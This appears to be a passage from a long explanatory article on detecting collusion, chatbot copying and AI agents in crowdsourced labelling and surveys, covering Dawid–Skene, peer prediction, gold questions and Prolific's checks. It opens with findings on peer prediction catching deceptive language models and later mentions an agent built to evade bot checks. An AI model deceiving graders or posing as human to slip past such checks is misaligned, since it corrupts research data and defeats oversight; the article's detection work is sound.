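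Peer prediction was also better at spotting deceptive models when the predicting model was much smaller than them. It still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the predictor's size, whereas direct grading did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size.

In the training experiment, however, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive, so most of the answers came from models that were not trying to mislead. Qiu and colleagues proved that a model gains nothing by deceiving alone, but their theorems do not cover collusion, which they call a challenging problem that needs further research.

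## Finding copied answers from the answers alone

A requester who cannot make copying unprofitable can still look for it after collecting the answers. Statisticians have developed several methods that need little more than a table of each worker's answers. Some look for workers whose answers carry no information, and others for pairs of workers who match suspiciously often or who agree only where a chatbot would have given the same answer.

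### Estimating errors without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They devised it for medical records, where the people recording a patient's details make mistakes and nobody has the true answers. The method alternates between using its current best answers to estimate each worker's errors and using those estimates to revise the answers. Requesters usually start it from the majority vote.

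Suppose five workers answer eight yes-or-no questions:

| Worker | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
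| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **yes** |

If the majority answers are right, five questions have the answer "yes" and three have the answer "no". A and B answer "yes" to four of the five and none of the three. C and D answer "yes" to four of the five and one of the three. E answers "yes" to all eight.

The method now recalculates the answer to question 8, where A and B are outvoted. If the true answer is "yes", the chance of these five votes is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.026. If it is "no", the chance is 1 × 1 × ⅓ × ⅓ × 1, or 0.111. E's vote multiplies both figures by one, so it has no effect. After allowing for "yes" being the more common answer (five questions to three), the probability of "no" is 72%, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The next round re-estimates everyone's error rates using this probability, and the rounds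 continue until the estimates stop changing.

Ipeirotis used the method on workers who rated websites from G (general audience) to X (pornography). One worker gave a G to 99.9% of the general-audience sites, but also to 99.2% of the pornographic ones. If a site is equally likely to be G or X, a G from this worker raises the probability that it is G from 50% to 50.2%.

Such a worker can have a lower error rate than a careful one, so Ipeirotis instead scores workers by how much uncertainty their answers leave. If four ratings are equally common, an answer from someone who always says G leaves a 75% chance of guessing the true rating wrong. For a good worker in his example, that chance is about 2%, which gives a quality score of 1 − 0.02/0.75, or 97%, while the worker who always says G scores zero.

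These estimates need a lot of data. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), a comparison of methods for combining crowd answers, describes a public set of website ratings with 3,317 labels from 269 workers, or about 12 per worker. An error table for four categories has 12 independent entries, so the average worker supplies about one answer for each entry to be estimated.

Results on real data vary accordingly. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) reports results for the full Dawid–Skene method. On the 108 bird photographs that Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used to test their voting rule, the method got 88.0% right, against 75.9% for a majority vote. On another set, where workers had to say whether a bird was a duck, it got only 60.0% right, against 69.2% for a majority vote.

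### When copiers look like experts

Workers A and B gave the same answer to all eight questions. They may be the two best workers, or B may have copied everything from A. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, so it rates both as experts.

The distinction determines the answer to question 8. If A and B together count as only one vote and the estimated error rates stay the same, the probability of "yes" is 66%, so the original majority answer stands.

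A larger matching group can completely control the accuracy estimates. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, ten workers answer yes-or-no questions. Five honest workers answer independently and are right 70% of the time. The other five all submit the same random guess, which wins the initial majority vote unless every honest worker opposes it, producing a tie. If a coin toss breaks ties, the first round rates the copiers as 96% accurate and the honest workers as 54% accurate, although their true accuracies are 50% and 70%. The second round then gives the copiers more weight.

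Song and colleagues found that majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method were both close to 50% accurate in this case. When only three of the ten workers copied, and their shared answer was as good as anyone else's, a version of Dawid–Skene that estimated each worker's accuracy did worse than a plain majority vote. Both methods counted the shared answer three times, but the Dawid–Skene version also wrongly rated the copiers as experts.

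The method coped well with three workers who always gave the same wrong answer on purpose, because it identified them as reliably wrong and reversed their votes. It failed when they did this on half the questions and answered the rest honestly.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

Careful workers match because they are both right, so a high match rate alone proves little. It is more informative to ask how unusual the shared answer was. Suppose a share *q* of workers give a certain answer to a question. Two independent workers both give it with probability *q*². If one copies the other, the probability is *q*. Copying therefore makes the match more likely by a factor of 1/*q*:

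| Answer both workers gave | Share of workers giving it | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 80% | 64% | 80% | 1.25 |
| A common mistake | 15% | 2.25% | 15% | 6.7 |
| A rare mistake | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

One shared rare mistake is about as strong a sign of copying as 21 shared right answers. The formula uses only how common each answer is, so it works without an answer key, even on questions of taste. If a question misleads many honest workers, their mistake is common, so sharing it counts for less.

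A factor of 100 is still not proof of copying. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, so a coincidence with a probability of one in 100,000 per pair should turn up about five times. Honest workers can also share a series of unusual answers if they misread the instructions the same way or have the same minority taste.

The evidence weakens further when many people copy from one source. If 30% of the crowd takes a wrong answer from the same chatbot, that answer is no longer rare, and the factor for sharing it is at most 3.3. Comparing pairs of accounts is therefore better at finding a few that share a private source than at finding many that use the same public chatbot.

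### Raters who admitted copying

Detection methods are hard to test because copiers rarely confess. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses data from a large e-commerce company in which some did. Of 123 people who rated 20 products from 1 to 10, 36 later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven. They apparently wanted to be paid without doing the work and had no interest in promoting a product. They changed some of the copied ratings slightly, presumably to avoid detection, so a search for identical answers would have missed them.

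The researchers subtracted each product's average from its ratings, which makes unusual opinions count for more. They then compared every pair of raters by cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together:

similarity = Σ *a*ₜ*b*ₜ / (√Σ *a*ₜ² × √Σ *b*ₜ²)

Here *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the amounts by which the two raters' scores for product *t* differ from the average. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the researchers flagged any pair above 0.85.

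For example, suppose three products have average ratings of 8, 5 and 6. One rater gives them 3, 9 and 6, a second gives 4, 9 and 5, and a third gives 9, 4 and 6. Without subtracting the averages, the first rater has a similarity of 0.99 with the second and 0.76 with the third, because all ratings are positive numbers. After subtracting them, the similarities are 0.98 and −0.99, because the first two raters share unusual opinions and the third has the opposite ones.

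KhudaBukhsh and colleagues report that their method classified 93.5% of raters correctly on the real ratings. It found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. These percentages fit a result in which the method flagged 42 raters, 36 of them colluders, and missed two colluders. That makes 38 colluders, two more than had confessed, according to the paper. Some of the six apparent false alarms may also have been copiers who did not admit it.

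The result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose it over several alternatives partly because it did best on these same ratings, and the company's other data from the same surveys contained no known collusion. In simulations with 60 raters, half of them colluding, the method found 93% of the colluders, and 99% of the raters it flagged were colluding. But the simulated colluders behaved exactly as the researchers assumed, each copying a group leader and adding a little random noise.

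Correcting the average ratings was easier than identifying every colluder. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues counted each detected group as one rater whose score was the group's average. Before this correction, collusion shifted the average rating by at least 5.3% for half the products, and by 17.9% for the worst affected. Afterwards, the median error was 0.7% and the largest was 2.9%.

They warn that the method may work less well on tasks with right answers, because accurate workers would give similar answers. Most questions that requesters put to a vote are of this kind.

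### Estimating how often two workers collude

Song and colleagues deal with right answers by asking whether two workers match more often than their accuracy would explain. They give each pair a collusion rate *H*, the share of questions on which the two share an answer instead of working separately. If the workers' accuracy is known, the basic estimate is:

*H* = (observed match rate − match rate expected from independent work) / (1 − match rate expected from independent work)

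Two workers who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions should match on 68% of them. If they match on 84%, *H* is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 50%. Two experts who are each right 99% of the time should match on 98%, so if they do, their *H* is zero.

The method has to estimate accuracy, collusion and the true answers together. It sets weak signs of collusion to zero to limit false alarms, and gives less weight to matching answers from pairs that appear to collude. To keep the calculation manageable, it counts a shared mistake the same as a shared right answer, which discards the strongest evidence of collusion.

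In the simulation where five of ten workers shared a random guess, this raised accuracy from about 50% to over 80%, given enough questions. The results on real labels were much less consistent. On the bird photographs, a model with a single accuracy figure for all workers flagged 446 of the 741 pairs as colluding. A model with a full error table for each worker flagged none and was more accurate. On the duck photographs, a model with one accuracy figure per worker flagged 1,300 of 1,310 pairs.

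Nobody knows whether anyone colluded on those photographs, but it is unlikely that nearly every pair did. More likely, some pictures misled many people in the same way, and the model treated their shared mistakes as copying because it did not account for this. A requester who refused payment on such evidence would punish people for finding the same picture confusing.

Song and colleagues also tried the method on the product ratings collected by KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, after grouping the ten-point scale into four bands. The more detailed models recovered the colluding groups fairly clearly but also produced some false detections.

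### Discounting what a chatbot would have said

Writing style often reveals that someone copied a written answer from a chatbot. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers mentioned an AI-like writing style. Ticked boxes have no writing style to check, so the method of Zhang, Pang and colleagues relies on the requester being able to ask a chatbot the same questions.

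It extends correlated agreement, the payment rule that subtracts matches on different questions from matches on the same one. Copiers beat that rule because a chatbot's answers change from question to question. The new version compares only questions on which the requester's model gave the same answer:

1. Ask a language model the questions, or a sample of them, and group them by its answer *k*.
2. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, calculate how much more often a worker and a peer give them together than chance would predict within the group:

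   Δ(*i*, *j* | *k*) = P(worker says *i* and peer says *j* | model says *k*) − P(worker says *i* | model says *k*) × P(peer says *j* | model says *k*)

3. Set *S*(*i*, *j* | *k*) to 1 if Δ is positive, so that the two answers count as agreeing, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Score the worker on each question by comparing the worker's answer with a peer's answer to that question, and then with the same peer's answer to a different question from the same group:

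   Score = *S*(answers to the same question | *k*) − *S*(answers to different questions | *k*)

5. Average the scores within each group, then weight the groups by how often the model gave each answer.

Suppose that half of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the true answer "yes", and that honest workers and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The model says "yes" to 500 questions, and "yes" is correct for 400 of them. An honest worker says "yes" to 68% of these 500. Two honest workers give the same answer to 68% of them, because their accuracy doesn't depend on what the model said. If their answers come from two different questions in this group, they match with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.565. The match rates are the same for the 500 questions where the model says "no".

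| Worker and peer | Match on the same question | Match on different questions in the group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| One honest, one copies the model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Both copy the model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the original rule, two copiers scored 0.50 and two honest workers scored 0.18. Under the new rule, copiers gain nothing from the chatbot because their answer never changes within each group. The new rule still rewards accuracy, and a worker who is right 90% of the time scores 0.154 when paired with an average honest peer.

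### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels with artificial cheaters. In one collection, five Mechanical Turk workers had labelled each of 3,459 social-media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the other, Prolific workers had rated their preferences between pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers treated these as four datasets, one for each kind of judgement.

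They replaced up to 20% of the workers with each of three types of cheater: those who copied a language model, those who guessed at random, and those who nearly always gave the most common label. They then scored everyone and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

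With GPT-4 supplying the copied answers and, in separate runs, the requester's, the average AUCs were:

| Method | Hatefulness | Offensiveness | Toxicity | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with other workers | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Matches that differ from the model's answer | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
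| Correlated agreement, grouped by the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new method did much better than the others on preferences but only slightly better on hatefulness. It was also more consistent. On the mixtures of cheaters that were hardest for each method, its 10th-percentile AUC on preferences was 0.77, compared with 0.45 or less for the others. An AUC below 0.5 means that the cheaters tended to score higher than the real workers.

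The new method had the highest average in 13 of the 20 combinations of four datasets and five language models, tied for first in two and was beaten in five. It fell furthest behind on preferences copied from GPT-3.5, where it scored 0.91 and the Dawid–Skene method scored 0.96. Zhang and colleagues explain that older methods do well when copiers are few or use different models, because the copiers' answers then stand out from the crowd's.

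An AUC of 0.85 is useful for choosing whose work to review, but it is poor grounds for rejecting that work. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 workers cheat and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 120 of the cheaters would also flag about 225 honest people, nearly two thirds of everyone flagged. The true separation may be somewhat better than measured, because some workers counted as honest may have cheated when they made the original labels.

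When 15% of workers copied, model answers to half the questions were enough for the requester to beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case but one. Model answers to a fifth of the questions were sometimes enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rougher version for free text, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4 score each review on 19 qualities, such as clarity and novelty, then removed the part of those scores that aligned with the scores of a model-written review. Comparing what remained caught more simulated cheaters than comparing the reviews directly. The mathematical guarantees do not apply to this version.

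### Where the method breaks down

The guarantee against every kind of cheating holds only if the answers the requester collects from a model explain almost all of the agreement among copiers. In the tests, they did not. Even when all the answers came from the same model, two runs agreed with each other in ways that a third run did not explain.

A weaker condition is enough when workers answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After removing the agreement that the model explains, real workers must agree with one another more than copiers agree with each other or with real workers. This nearly always held when the requester used the same model as the copier. The exception was GPT-4 on preferences, where two runs had more of this remaining agreement than two people did (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure). The method still did well there, probably because at most a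 fifth of the workers were copying, so most copiers were compared with real people.

The weaker condition does not cover workers who form their own view and then combine it with the chatbot's, for example by saying "yes" if either would. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which this blending scores higher than honesty, but they consider the strategy complex and impractical. That may be true of a deliberate scheme, but people could quite plausibly work this way as a matter of habit. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that workers who saw a model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them, although the suggestions did not make them any faster. Someone who reads every question and defers to a chatbot when in doubt would look much like someone who copies only some of the time.

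The requester may also pick the wrong model. In the 80% example, suppose the copiers use one chatbot and the requester uses another whose errors are unrelated. Two copiers then score 1 − 0.565, or 0.435, nearly four times the 0.115 that two honest workers score. If the two chatbots give the same answer 84% of the time, as different models did in Hossain and colleagues' safety comparisons, two copiers still score 0.27. They score below two honest workers only once the chatbots match on about 94% of questions.

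Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring workers against several models and keeping each worker's lowest score. This worked when cheaters chose between two models and the requester had answers from both. They did not test it on cheaters who used a model the requester had left out. They also argue that copying is less of a concern when every cheater uses a different model. This is only partly reassuring, because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

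A better chatbot causes another difficulty. The score rewards agreement that the model does not explain, and an accurate model leaves little to explain. If honest workers are right with probability *p* and the model with probability *m*, two honest workers score

2(2*p* − 1)² × *m*(1 − *m*)

| Model's accuracy | Honest score when workers are 80% accurate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.180 |
| 80% | 0.115 |
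| 90% | 0.065 |
| 95% | 0.034 |
| 100% | 0 |

Copiers of that model always score zero, and honest workers become harder to distinguish from them as the model gets more accurate. If the requester compares each answer with one peer's, an honest worker must answer about 140 questions for the expected score to reach twice its margin of random error when the model is 80% accurate, and about 1,500 when it is 95% accurate. Workers in the tests labelled an average of 73 comments or about 180 preference pairs each.

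Zhang and colleagues accept that the method suits tasks where human judgement is still the standard. If a model is much better than people, the agreement it doesn't explain may be mostly mistakes that people share, and those mistakes would raise the score.

This matters more in 2026 than when Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, all long since overtaken. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that newer models could cheaply complete the tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and that telling a model to behave like a human participant did not detectably change its performance. Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' tests with models of that generation, or with workers who were really copying.

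## Checks on workers, accounts and behaviour

Statistical methods work only on finished answers. Requesters and platforms can also test workers directly, verify who holds each account and record how each worker fills in a page. All of these checks sometimes flag honest workers, and where few workers cheat, they can flag more honest workers than cheaters.

### Gold questions

A gold question tests a worker against a known answer, so the result doesn't depend on anyone else's vote. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe gold questions as the most common quality check in paid crowd work. Good gold questions have objective answers spread evenly over the options, look like the ordinary questions and are rarely repeated for the same worker. This requires a large set written for the particular job, which is expensive because experts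 usually have to supply the answers. If a requester keeps reusing a small set, groups of workers can learn to recognise it.

Random checks can give workers a reason to read, as described earlier, but identifying a careless worker takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose a requester wants to tell a worker who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from someone who guesses. With *n* gold questions and a pass mark of *k*, a worker with accuracy *p* passes with probability

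P(pass) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* of the *n* questions right.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Guessers who pass | 80% accurate workers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

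The test needs at least 28 questions to keep both errors below 5%. The workers in the experiment by Vuurens and colleagues gave about 26 answers each, so the test would have been longer than the job. For a worker who answers 1,000 questions, it adds less than 3% to the cost.

Splitting the correct answers evenly between "yes" and "no" also catches scripts that give the same answer every time. If 14 of the 28 correct answers are "yes", a script that always answers "yes" gets 14 right and always fails. But the test cannot screen out people who copy from a chatbot that is at least as accurate as honest workers.

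Honest workers of moderate skill often fail the test. Someone who is right 70% of the time fails it 32% of the time, although a majority vote of three such workers, answering independently, would be right on 78% of questions. A mistake in the answer key hurts careful workers most, because their correct answers are marked wrong.

### Repeated questions

A requester without known answers can ask the same question twice and check whether the worker's answers agree. Williams, Goh and colleagues tested this on 402 Mechanical Turk workers in *Deja Vu* (2017). Each worker counted either flowers in ten images of pressed-plant specimens or the Greek letter tau in ten images of ancient papyri. One of the ten images was a repeat, sometimes flipped, and at least 90% of workers said they had not noticed the repeat.

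Workers who gave similar counts both times were more accurate on the flower task, but consistency had no detectable relation to accuracy on the papyri, presumably because a worker can misread a letter the same way twice. Closeness to the other workers' median count predicted accuracy on both tasks. Agreement is most informative when workers have no reason to match one another, as was the case here because they earned a flat $2.00.

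Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will contradict themselves on about half of the repeats, but someone who always gives the same answer never will. Williams and colleagues removed 14 workers who had entered a count of 1 for every image, and all 14 would have passed the consistency test. Honest workers who are unsure may fail it, and the requester pays twice for every repeated question.

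Pairs of contradictory statements are better for detecting workers who agree with everything. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* cites a 2025 study by Kay that used pairs such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and on Connect, another research platform, people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, and neither attention checks nor filtering for workers with good reputations corrected this.

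### Identity and duplicate accounts

Majority voting assumes that different accounts belong to different people. Prolific checks this before a worker can take any study. According to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*, a new worker photographs a physical identity document and records a short video of their face while turning their head. Prolific also checks phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, and bans duplicate accounts.

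Prolific later requests face scans, without warning, to check that the account's owner is still the one doing the work. Workers have one hour to complete each scan. Prolific suspends accounts that fail and makes anyone who misses the deadline repeat the entire sign-up process.

Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* also says that the company invites 13% of applicants from its waiting list and that 55% of those pass the entry checks, or about 7% overall. It puts the share of fraudulent identities that pass verification below 0.1%, a figure from the supplier of the technology. Even if that figure is right, it only concerns who holds the account, and a verified person can still take an answer from a chatbot.

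The checks can exclude or delay honest workers. Prolific normally accepts people from 40 countries and territories who have a valid document from the place where they live. Anyone whose account Prolific closes after a failed check may not open another. A worker who is away from their phone for an hour at the wrong time has to start again. GSA, the US government agency that runs many shared federal services, has recruited volunteers for a study of identity checks on the grounds that the technology "doesn't work equally for everyone".

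Matching internet addresses is easier but less reliable. Wang and colleagues, who used passwords and PINs to find duplicate accounts, warn that address matching also flags different students on one campus or different employees in one building.

### The "100% Human Guarantee"

Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but the company pays only when its own bot check, running inside the study, gives a submission its lowest rating. Requesters receive nothing for an agent that passes both the entry checks and the bot check, although that is the case they would most want to insure against.

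Under the offer, Prolific pays the requester double the cost of an eligible submission in credits, which cannot be exchanged for cash. The requester must have published the study after 31 March 2026, during the campaign, using one of four supported survey tools with the bot check switched on. The offer excludes researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil, submissions with a middling rating, and submissions from people who copied from a chatbot. Prolific does not accept evidence from any other detection method.

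Each flag costs Prolific money, so the guarantee shows that the company expects few of them, but it is not independent evidence that every respondent is human.

### Typing, pasting and timing

The bot check is one of several methods based on how someone completes a page. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's own comparison of seven methods. The company gave one survey to 125 people with high approval ratings and had five AI agents complete it 25 times each. Prolific had built one of the agents itself to avoid detection.

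| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI models | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA risk score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

The check may still make errors despite its perfect score. If it wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would still pass all 125 in more than a quarter of such tests. The 125 agent runs also came from only five agents, so they are weak evidence of how the check would perform on others. Gordon adds that the cut-offs for mouse movements probably need adjusting for each survey.

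Catching people who consult a chatbot is harder, because a real person is at the keyboard. Xu and Malkin looked for respondents who copied survey text and also pasted text from elsewhere, or who pasted repeatedly. They also included respondents who admitted using AI. A single copy or paste was weak evidence, since 30.7% of respondents had copied or pasted something.

Other signs did worse. Flagging people who often switched to another browser tab matched the main rule's verdict for 79.9% of respondents, but flagging nobody would have matched it for 77%. The published scores imply that the tab rule flagged 24 of the 46 suspected chatbot users and 18 other people. Suspected users and other respondents made almost the same number of mouse clicks. The suspected users took longer (a median of about ten minutes against six), although the difference was not statistically significant. A filter for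 unusually fast work would therefore have missed most of them.

Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a chatbot. They measured how well one sign of chatbot use agreed with others, so the true error rates are unknown.

For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025, which gave them evidence that a reviewer can check. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or made far too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged answer with the keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted text that they apparently had not typed, even though the studies included measures to deter this.

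Those participants outscored the others on the tasks by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a test of accuracy would have favoured them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their questionnaire answers were less consistent. Asher and colleagues estimate that this much undetected cheating can shrink a measured effect by 10% and raise the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

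Keystroke records show that text came from somewhere else, but they do not identify the source. An honest worker who drafts an answer in another program leaves a similar record. Prolific tells requesters not to use its bot check when participants need assistive technology, because it may flag them wrongly. Keystroke records are also intrusive, and Xu and Malkin advise telling participants about them.

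### Why text detectors cannot judge a ticked box

Text detectors look for wording that is more common in model-written text than in human writing, and they need enough words for a pattern to appear. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) found that answers to open survey questions are often too short for this. Its human judges, students familiar with computer science, correctly identified the author of a text about 76% of the time.

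Detectors also differ in how often they wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that users first set the highest rate of such errors they will accept and then compare tools. Of the tools tested, only Pangram could keep that rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

A ticked box contains no wording to analyse, so a chatbot's "yes" looks the same as a person's. If chatbots answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time and people do so 60% of the time, a "yes" is only 1.33 times as likely to have come from a chatbot. If 1% of all answers come from chatbots, a "yes" raises the probability that a given answer did from 1% to about 1.3%. No detector can tell from one tick whether a chatbot gave the answer, but evidence from many questions can add up, which is how the statistical methods in the previous section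 work.

Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's optional check for chatbot use covers only open-ended questions. They recommend extending such checks to questions that ask for a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, as in the ChatGPT histories, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 submissions, it would flag 90 of the 100 assisted ones and 495 of the 9,900 unassisted ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

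In general, if a share *r* of submissions are assisted, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others:

Share of flags that are right = *rc* ÷ (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*)

The table also applies this to three of Prolific's reported results. The percentages at the top are the actual share of submissions that are of the kind the check is meant to detect.

| Check | 1% | 10% | 30% |
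|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 15% | 67% | 89% |
| Prolific's check for chatbot help (79%, 0.6%) | 57% | 94% | 98% |
| reCAPTCHA score for agents (96%, 7%) | 12% | 60% | 85% |
| Visual illusions for agents (100%, 29%) | 3% | 28% | 60% |

Prolific tells researchers that 98.7% of the flags raised by its check for chatbot help are correct. That figure applies to its test, in which just over half of the answers appear to have been AI-assisted, judging by the other published figures. If 1% of answers were AI-assisted, 57% of the same check's flags would be correct.

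Even that estimate may be too high. Prolific says it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions, but its figures fit together better if the wrongly flagged submissions are 0.6% of all the answers in the test. About 1.1% of genuine answers would then be wrongly flagged, and only about 41% of flags would be right. On open-ended tasks like those studied by Asher and colleagues, where assistance is more common, most flags would be right under either reading.

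A low flag rate is also hard to interpret. Prolific reports that an audit in January 2026 flagged 0.8% of responses for AI-generated content. If the audit used a check with a 0.6% false positive rate, it would have flagged nearly as many responses without any AI use.

If checks wrongly flagged 5% of an honest worker's submissions and requesters rejected every flagged one, the worker's approval rate would fall over time to 95%, below the 99% that many Mechanical Turk requesters demanded.

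### Vetting workers across studies

A platform can reduce these errors by looking at a worker's record over many studies. Sehgal and colleagues recommend this because a few workers accounted for most of the assistance they found. They cite an evaluation of Mechanical Turk workers approved by the research company CloudResearch (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that such vetting has improved data quality.

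Even heavy users would not be easy to spot. The published totals imply that the 21 heaviest users in the ChatGPT histories had help with only about 6% of their submissions. If every study used Prolific's check, it would catch about 45% of assisted submissions, because it covers only written answers and misses some of those. Over 100 submissions, a heavy user would average about three flags and an honest worker 0.6. Reviewing everyone with three or more flags would catch nearly two thirds of the heavy users, but would also bring in about 2% of honest workers.

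That calculation assumes that false flags are independent of each other. But a worker who always drafts answers in another program could be flagged repeatedly, and would look more suspicious the longer they worked.

Approval rates are a poor substitute for this kind of record. Requesters approve nearly all AI-assisted work, so their approvals provide almost no information about it. Wang and colleagues cite two Mechanical Turk surveys by Dupuis and colleagues with different entry rules. When workers needed 50 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, 12.4% of responses were usable, compared with 31.3% when they needed 1,000 tasks and a 98% rate. Even the stricter rule, which excluded newcomers, left most of the responses unusable.

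Requesters can also vet workers themselves. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests assessing people in a first study and inviting those who do well to the main study. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) found that five language models could answer most of the screening questions widely used in surveys of software developers, and recommend that paid surveys invite only developers the researchers already know. This gives up quick access to many strangers, which is the main attraction of a crowd.

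### Clear rules, pay and human review

Asking workers not to use AI reduced its use somewhat in the summarising experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises also giving a reason. A clear rule also makes it fairer to reject work later, because the worker knew the standard.

Some AI agents obey such requests too. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three commercial agents. Gemini refused every version. When the survey included a request to answer without AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed 7 of 30, each time ticking that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Across all versions, Claude and Perplexity nearly always reported being AI when they completed a survey with a question about it. Such a question is easy to add, though later agents may behave differently.

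Disabling copy and paste also helped in the summarising experiment. But when Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 Mechanical Turk respondents, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% still seemed to have used a model. Xu and Malkin advise requesters to leave pasting enabled and record when workers paste.

Prolific also suggests asking about recent personal experience, which a chatbot cannot know. That may help in a survey, but it cannot help a majority vote, which needs questions that several people can answer the same way.

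Prolific requires requesters to pay at least $8 an hour and argues that fair pay encourages careful work. There is less evidence that it reduces chatbot use. Xu and Malkin flagged a far larger share of respondents on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific despite paying $15 an hour on both, so decent pay clearly wasn't enough to ensure good work, though it may still be necessary.

When a check flags a worker, the requester has to decide what to do with the submission. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting a submission, which denies the worker pay and harms their reputation, from excluding it, which only removes the answer from the analysis. Prolific says suspicion alone does not justify rejection, and advises researchers to write their exclusion rules before collecting data. However, it recommends rejecting submissions with its lowest rating after a "brief manual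 review".

Flagged workers first receive a warning, according to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, and support staff cannot lift or shorten the ban. A person reviews the case before Prolific puts an account on hold, and workers can dispute a rejection.

How much a review helps depends on what the reviewer can see. If reviewers read the 585 flagged submissions from the earlier example and judged authorship correctly 76% of the time, like the students, they would confirm 68 of the 90 correct flags and 119 of the 495 false ones. Nearly two thirds of the workers rejected as a result would still be honest. Comparing keystrokes with the finished text gives a reviewer better evidence, but only for written answers.

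Wrongly excluding answers costs much less than wrongly rejecting them. If each submission pays $1, a requester who drops all 585 answers but still pays for them spends $90 on assisted work. Rejecting them all would save that $90 but withhold $495 from honest workers.
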